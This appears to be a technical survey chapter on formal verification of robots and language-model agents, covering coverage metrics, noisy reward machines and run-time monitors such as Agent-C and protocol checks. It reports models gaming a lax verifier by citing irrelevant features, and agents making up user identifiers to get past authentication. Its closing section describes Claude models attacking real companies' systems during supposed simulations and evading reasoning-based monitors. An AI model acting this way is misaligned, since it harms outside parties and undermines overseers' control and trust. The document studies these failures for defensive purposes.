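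In the original hospital, with the policy fixed to the service route, the route visits seven places. Flipping c in any of them makes G not-c fail, while flipping p or d has no effect anywhere.

The usual count treats a state as covered if flipping any one proposition there changes whether a property holds. By that count, G not-c alone covers all seven places, and a blocked fire exit on the route would not lower the score. Counting each proposition separately is more informative. If a fire officer adds the proposition "the robot is blocking an exit" to the model but nobody writes an invariant for it, coverage for that proposition is zero, which shows that no property depends on it. But a program cannot flip a proposition that nobody has defined, so coverage cannot reveal that the proposition was missing in the first place. In *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, Chockler,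 Kupferman and Vardi give a reason to expect such omissions. The designer often writes the specification, and so has probably overlooked any behaviour missing from it.

High coverage is also not evidence that the labels are right. In the new wing, marking the preparation room as c would make the invariant fail, so the room counts as covered even though its label is wrong. Coverage is more useful here for listing the labels on which a verdict depends. The verdict for the service route depends on seven labels, which someone can confirm by walking the route.

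If the robot visits a place repeatedly, the result can depend on how many of the visits the flip affects. Chockler and colleagues define three versions, which flip the label at every visit, at a single visit, or at some of the visits. Flipping d at every visit to the ward makes "deliveries never stop" false, but flipping it at one visit does not. For G not-c, one flip is enough to make the formula false, so the three versions agree.

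The direct method runs the model checker once for each proposition in each state. For single flips, Chockler and colleagues avoid this by reusing the product of the model and the automaton that detects violations. The model checker has already computed which pairs of model and automaton states are reachable and which could lead to a violation. A flip matters if reading the changed label takes a reachable pair to one that could lead to a violation.

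Chockler and colleagues exclude inputs from coverage because the environment can set them to any value, so the model already includes every value. That assumption fails for the hospital model, which leaves out alarms, so flipping the input is informative. Setting a to true in any stretch of passage makes G (a → s) fail because the robot is moving there. The failed check shows the engineer that the robot would keep moving in a fire.

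### Reward machines that read unreliable detectors

Vacuity and coverage tests assume that the robot will read the same labels as the model contains. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study agents that never see the true propositions, only a detector's guesses. The true rewards are available during training but not afterwards. They compare three ways of keeping track of the machine's state:

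- The naive method treats each guess as a fact.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for every machine state, and treats the detector's errors at different steps as independent.
- Temporal dependency modelling trains a model to estimate the machine's state from the whole history.

In one test, an agent drives along a road to fetch a package and bring it home. If it runs a red light, it receives a penalty when it gets home. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through the intersection. The light is usually not red, so the naive method inferred that no violation had happened, and the agent often reversed through red lights even though training used the true penalty. With either of the other methods, the agent waited for green.

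Independent updating failed in a different test, where a mining robot had to bring gold to a depot. At one square, the detector gave a 0.3 probability of gold. After k digs there, the method's estimated probability that the robot had gold was 1 − 0.7ᵏ, or 0.51 after two digs. The true probability stayed at 0.3, because the square yielded gold either every time or never. The robot learned to dig repeatedly in the same places.

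The same problem affects the invariant's automaton. Suppose the hospital robot waits for 50 steps beside a sign that makes its detector 2% confident of c. The belief in a violation should be 2%, but independent updating raises it to 64% and the naive method puts it at zero.

Temporal dependency modelling performed nearly as well in all the tests as an agent that saw the true labels. But its model predicts the states of one particular reward machine, so a revision that changes those states requires new training data. Li and colleagues warn that there may be too little data on rare transitions, such as entering the corridor for a robot that normally stays out of it. The detectors in the other two methods predict propositions, so an engineer can reuse them with a revised machine that has the same propositions.

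*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* presents a method that learns the reward machine itself from noisy labels. On tasks that required visiting a list of places in order, with detectors at 80% confidence, agents performed well with up to three places. Performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five, because error-free records of a completed task become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer.

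In another of its experiments, which used noisy detectors for coffee, decorations and the office, a correct hand-written machine did worse than a learned one. At every step, a little of the agent's belief moved wrongly into the "task complete" state, and over a long run this could end the task early. A machine can therefore pass every check on true labels and still be a poor choice for use with noisy detectors.

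All these methods deal with detectors whose output is uncertain or sometimes wrong. They do not help if the detector labels the preparation room as not sterile with complete confidence.

### Verifiers that give credit for what they cannot see

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured how such a blind spot affects training. Their language models had to cite the features of a request that explained why an access-control policy allowed or blocked it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can compute exactly which features mattered. The researchers trained models against verifiers with known defects and used an exact verifier to track the models' true scores.

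One defective verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it could not detect irrelevant ones. Over training, the models went from citing five or six of the ten features to about eight. In one run, the defective verifier's final score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the exact score reached 0.871 on average.

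The experiment is closer to the case of a missing proposition, because its verifier gave full credit to behaviour it could not detect. It does not cover a verifier that approves cases it cannot decide. The size of the effect is uncertain. In a second implementation, the experiment's verifier did harm in all ten training runs, but the loss was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original.

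Other errors did no harm. Deleting one rule from a policy can change 10% of its decisions, yet models trained against a verifier with a missing rule ended at 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as the exact version. The verifier still ranked most explanations correctly, and training depends mainly on the ranking. By the same logic, the hospital robot would go into an unmarked sterile room if it were on a shortcut, but not if it were at a dead end.

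Arunkumar and colleagues advise designers who cannot get an exact verifier to choose one that errs towards low scores. For labels, this means marking every unsurveyed place in the new wing as c until someone confirms that it is not sterile. The check then fails and returns the route through the preparation room as a witness. It also flags harmless rooms, so someone has to survey the wing before the revision can pass. The check still misses the fire exit, because the model has no proposition to mark it with.

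### Side effects of incomplete models

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) argues that cases like the fire exit are unavoidable. Any model of a complex real-world setting leaves something out, whether people write it or a program learns it, and an agent that plans with the model can cause harm because of what is missing.

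Designers sometimes leave things out of a model on purpose. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) studies planners that save time by ignoring some possible outcomes of an action. If an ignored outcome occurs, the agent stops and makes a new plan, but some states are unsafe to stop in. A hospital robot whose model ignored the swing door on the ramp might slip into the sterile corridor and stop there to plan a new route. The paper combines several rules for choosing which outcomes the model keeps. In its experiments, this significantly reduced the side effects without affecting the running time.

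That remedy works because the designer has a fuller model that shows which states are unsafe. No such model exists for the fire exit, so a person has to notice the hazard. A witness trace will not help, because the trace for that route is {p}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {d}, which looks like an ordinary delivery. If the checking program draws the run on a floor plan, with the robot's position at each step, a reviewer can see the robot parked in front of the exit. The engineer can then add a proposition for blocked exits, write an invariant that uses it, and repeat the check.

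## Applying the checks to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can call programs, known as tools, to do things like look up an order or issue a refund. It receives its task in ordinary language, with no objective written as a formula or a reward machine. The optimal-policy check cannot be run here because it needs a reward, a discount factor and an MDP, and all three are missing.

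The agent's tool calls do form a trace, with one call per moment. Let a mean that a customer authenticates successfully, and r that the agent reads an order record. The rule that authentication comes first is

(not-r) W a

where W, "weak until", works like U but also allows a never to happen.

A program can compare two versions of such rules as it would any other formulas. A monitor can also enforce them while the agent runs by checking each call before it executes and blocking the forbidden ones, as a shield does. If the monitor blocks every call that would break the rules, every trace the agent can produce satisfies them, which is the premise that was missing for the robot with the ramp. Any invariant the rules entail then holds whatever the agent is trying to do, and tightening the rules preserves it. As with Gordon's plans, the automaton limits what the agent can do.

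*VIGIL* (2026) cites a classic result by Schneider that a run-time monitor can enforce only safety properties. For example, a monitor can stop an agent from reading a record but cannot make it send a receipt.

### Enforcing rules with Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called Agent-C, whose rule language has five predicates. In the table below, P and Q are tools, and the last column gives the nearest temporal-logic formula for each predicate, leaving out conditions on the calls' arguments.

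| Predicate | Meaning | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forall | every call of P meets a condition | G (P → condition) |
| Exists | some call of P meets a condition | F (P and condition) |
| Before | every call of P has an earlier call of Q | (not-P) W Q |
| After | every call of P has a later call of Q | G (P → F Q) |
| Seq | a call of P happens, and later a call of Q | F (P and X F Q) |

Conditions can compare arguments, refer to the outputs of earlier calls, and look up stored data. One rule for a shop requires that, before the agent opens an order, it must have successfully looked up the customer by email, and the customer it found must own that order. To express this, plain LTL would need a separate proposition for every customer and order.

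Agent-C enforces the rules while the model is writing a call:

1. The model generates a tool name and then the arguments, and Agent-C checks each argument's type.
2. Agent-C looks up any stored data that the rules mention.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and asks a solver whether any continuation of that trace satisfies all the rules.
4. If the solver finds one, the call runs. If it finds none or times out, Agent-C discards the call, and the model writes another.
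5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C gives the model an error message instead.

Step 4 uses the model's probabilities to back up partway through a call, but providers of closed models do not expose them. For those models, Agent-C requests the whole call again.

Kamath and colleagues prove that under Agent-C, a trace that complies before a call still complies afterwards, and that every session that ends normally satisfies the rules. A trace complies if some continuation would satisfy the rules, where the solver can choose the results of future tool calls. Suppose every charge to a card needs a later receipt, and every receipt needs an earlier successful address lookup. Agent-C lets the agent charge the card first, because the lookup might succeed. If the lookup keeps failing, the session ends in an error state, which the theorem about whole sessions does not cover, and the customer has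 paid without getting a receipt. Reactive synthesis treats tool results as an opponent's moves, so it would delay the charge until the lookup had succeeded.

The proof also assumes that no other process changes the stored data, but in a busy shop, someone else could edit an order between the check and the call.

### Compliance and task success

The experiments used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a written policy. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it and follows the policy throughout.

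| Model and tasks | Compliance alone | Compliance with Agent-C | Success alone | Success with Agent-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
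| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The researchers also wrote 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 violated the policy in 29% of the retail tasks and 12% of the airline tasks on its own, and in none of them with Agent-C.

The success rates are more informative than the compliance rates, since the theorem already predicts full compliance. Agent-C raised success for every model in the table, and most for the weakest. But it did not always do best. With Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, AgentSpec, an older rule-based monitor, reached 38.7% success, though with only 79.3% compliance. Agent-C with Qwen3-32B also took 480 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 333 seconds for the model alone.

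A compliance score of 100% means the agent followed the encoded rules, at least one of which is looser than the policy. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The encoded rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the words "gift card". Unless another rule or the refund tool prevents it, the agent could send a refund to a stranger's gift card and still score 100%.

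A second weak point is the label for consent. Some actions require the customer's explicit approval, so the researchers added a tool that only records that approval in the trace. The model itself calls this tool. If it called the tool without asking the customer, the rule would still pass, just as the robot's invariant passes when a sterile room has no label.

### Blocking a call does not finish the task

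*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a different monitor on τ-bench with two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The monitor intercepted up to 94% of the non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. The agents often got past the authentication step by making up user identifiers. Agent-C's rule about opening orders would catch a made-up identifier, because the rule requires a successful lookup and a matching owner. The two studies used different models, so their success rates are not directly comparable, but Agent-C's results show that an agent can remain useful under enforcement.

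One likely reason for the difference is that a blocked agent may keep trying forbidden calls if nothing tells it what to do instead, as Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) observe in *MENTOR*. Their monitor translates a written manual into finite-trace LTL, then computes which tools are unsafe at each point and which would bring the agent closer to meeting its obligations. If an agent tries to book a flight before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking and suggests the distance check. With this help, small open models complied with the manuals more often than unassisted proprietary models.

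### Revising an agent's permissions

People revise these rules as often as they revise reward machines, and the effects can be just as hard to see. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, study permissions that an agent uses up. In their example, an agent may delete file A once and file B once. The monitor searches a list of permissions in order and spends the first that fits. The list starts with one deletion of B, followed by one deletion of A. Someone then widens the first entry to cover either file:

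| Deletions, in order | Old list | New list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B, then A | allowed | allowed |
| A, then B | allowed | blocked |
| A, then A | blocked | allowed |

The edit both adds and removes traces, although it looks like a weakening. Under the new list, deleting A first uses up the only permission that covers B. If the invariant is that the agent never deletes the same file twice, the last row is a harmful addition.

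Agenra uses the proof checker Lean to prove that a revision keeps every workflow the old permissions allowed. In a test on 51 revisions, it certified all 21 that kept every old workflow and none of the other 30. This check corresponds to the "old but not new" search, so it cannot establish safety. In another example from the paper, an agent may email a report once. Raising the limit to two passes the check because it keeps every old workflow, but it also lets the agent send the report twice. An engineer has to search for harmful additions separately.

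### What researchers have proved so far

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found no system with a formal guarantee that covers a whole task. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, usually because a claim rested on one or two studies in a narrow setting. Their survey mistakenly says that Agent-C does not report how often tasks end both safely and successfully, which is what Agent-C's success measure records.

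Every violation of a safety rule has a bad prefix, a finite initial part of the run that already breaks the rule. A run-time monitor that blocks each call that would complete a bad prefix therefore prevents violations for the whole run, however long it is. Describing such monitors as giving guarantees only for single steps or short stretches understates what they can do for safety rules. A language-model agent can also usually stop making calls, whereas a robot already on a ramp may slip whatever it does next. The monitor does not guarantee that the agent will finish its task.

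Several assumptions behind classical verification fail for these agents:

- **The plan exists before the run.** AgentProof, one of the tools in the survey, checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but someone has to fix the graph in advance. Most agents choose each call after seeing the result of the last one.
- **The model stays small.** The number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Verified systems in the survey handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while some software tasks take hundreds.
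- **The probabilities are known.** The same prompt can lead to different calls on different runs. Only one of the 38 studies used a probabilistic model, which it learned from recorded runs.
- **Agents can see the whole state.** If several agents cannot see one another's internal state and remember everything they have observed, no algorithm can decide in general what a group of them is able to force.
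- **The specification means what its author intended.** On one benchmark, GPT-4o wrote planning problems in a formal language with valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning.

The last figure comes from an older model and one planning language, and NeuroSTAR did much better on short, unambiguous requirements. But a valid formula can still misstate the intended requirement, and any check that relies on it will then give false assurance.

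### Checking the protocols that agents use

Agents reach tools and other agents through shared protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for tools and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) for delegating work. Unlike a language model, a protocol has a written specification, so ordinary model checking applies. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, checked five protocols against 11 security principles. They wrote each principle as an invariant in TLA+, a specification language based on temporal logic. Examples are:

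- when a session closes, its credentials stop working;
- an agent cannot delegate abilities that it does not have;
- every operation leaves a record.

The MCP model is based on 37 requirements from eight documents, each labeled mandatory, recommended or optional. It separates steps the protocol allows from those the environment may take by chance and those an attacker may take. The model checker TLC explored every reachable state of a small instance, testing one invariant at a time because it stops at the first violation. It found 33 violations across the five protocols.

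Some violations do not break a protocol's own rules, because the specification only recommends the protection or does not mention it. A violation can also come from a mistake in the model or from an ambiguous document. To tell these cases apart, Zheng and Zhang translate each counterexample into real requests and replay it against working software. They ran 42 such tests on development kits for two protocols and on official reference servers. They report that the tests confirmed violations but do not say how many of the 33, because disclosure to the developers was still under way.

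Replaying counterexamples identifies false alarms that arise when the model allows behavior the real system cannot produce, but it cannot find violations that the model misses. The instances had only two or three agents and two abilities, so passing the check does not show that larger systems would also pass.

Zheng and Zhang also modelled pairs of protocols joined by a bridge, a program that passes messages between them. Of 21 invariants for these combinations, 20 failed. For example, an operation that needs the user's consent under one protocol could go through another that doesn't require consent. Checking each protocol separately would not have revealed any of the 20 failures. But none of the protocols specifies how a bridge must behave, so the failures show only what the specifications permit. A carefully built bridge could still be safe.

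Results like these also go out of date. *AgentRFC* describes particular versions of protocols that change quickly, and the tools behind them change too. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), an MCP host chooses a tool's release separately from the description it shows the model. A call written for one release may therefore run on another and have a different effect, so the same rule can be right about the old release and wrong about the new one.

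### A false assumption about the environment

In 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions said each model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

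None of these incidents involved a formal check, but they are relevant because the instructions misstated which steps were possible. If an engineer had modelled the tests as the instructions described them, the model would have had no transition from the test environment to an outside system. The invariant "never enter a real company's system" would then have held for every policy in the model, even though the real environment had that transition.

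The false assumption does not fully explain what the models did. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the incidents, which the company then saw as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers replayed parts of the Claude Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Correcting the description of the environment would therefore not have been enough to make that model safe. But Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four incidents.

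Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the behaviour. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught it reliably. Others, which read the model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. A monitor like Agent-C reads only the calls and their results, so the model's reasoning cannot mislead it. But to enforce "stay within the exercise", it would need each system labelled as in or out of scope, and none of the instructions specified this.
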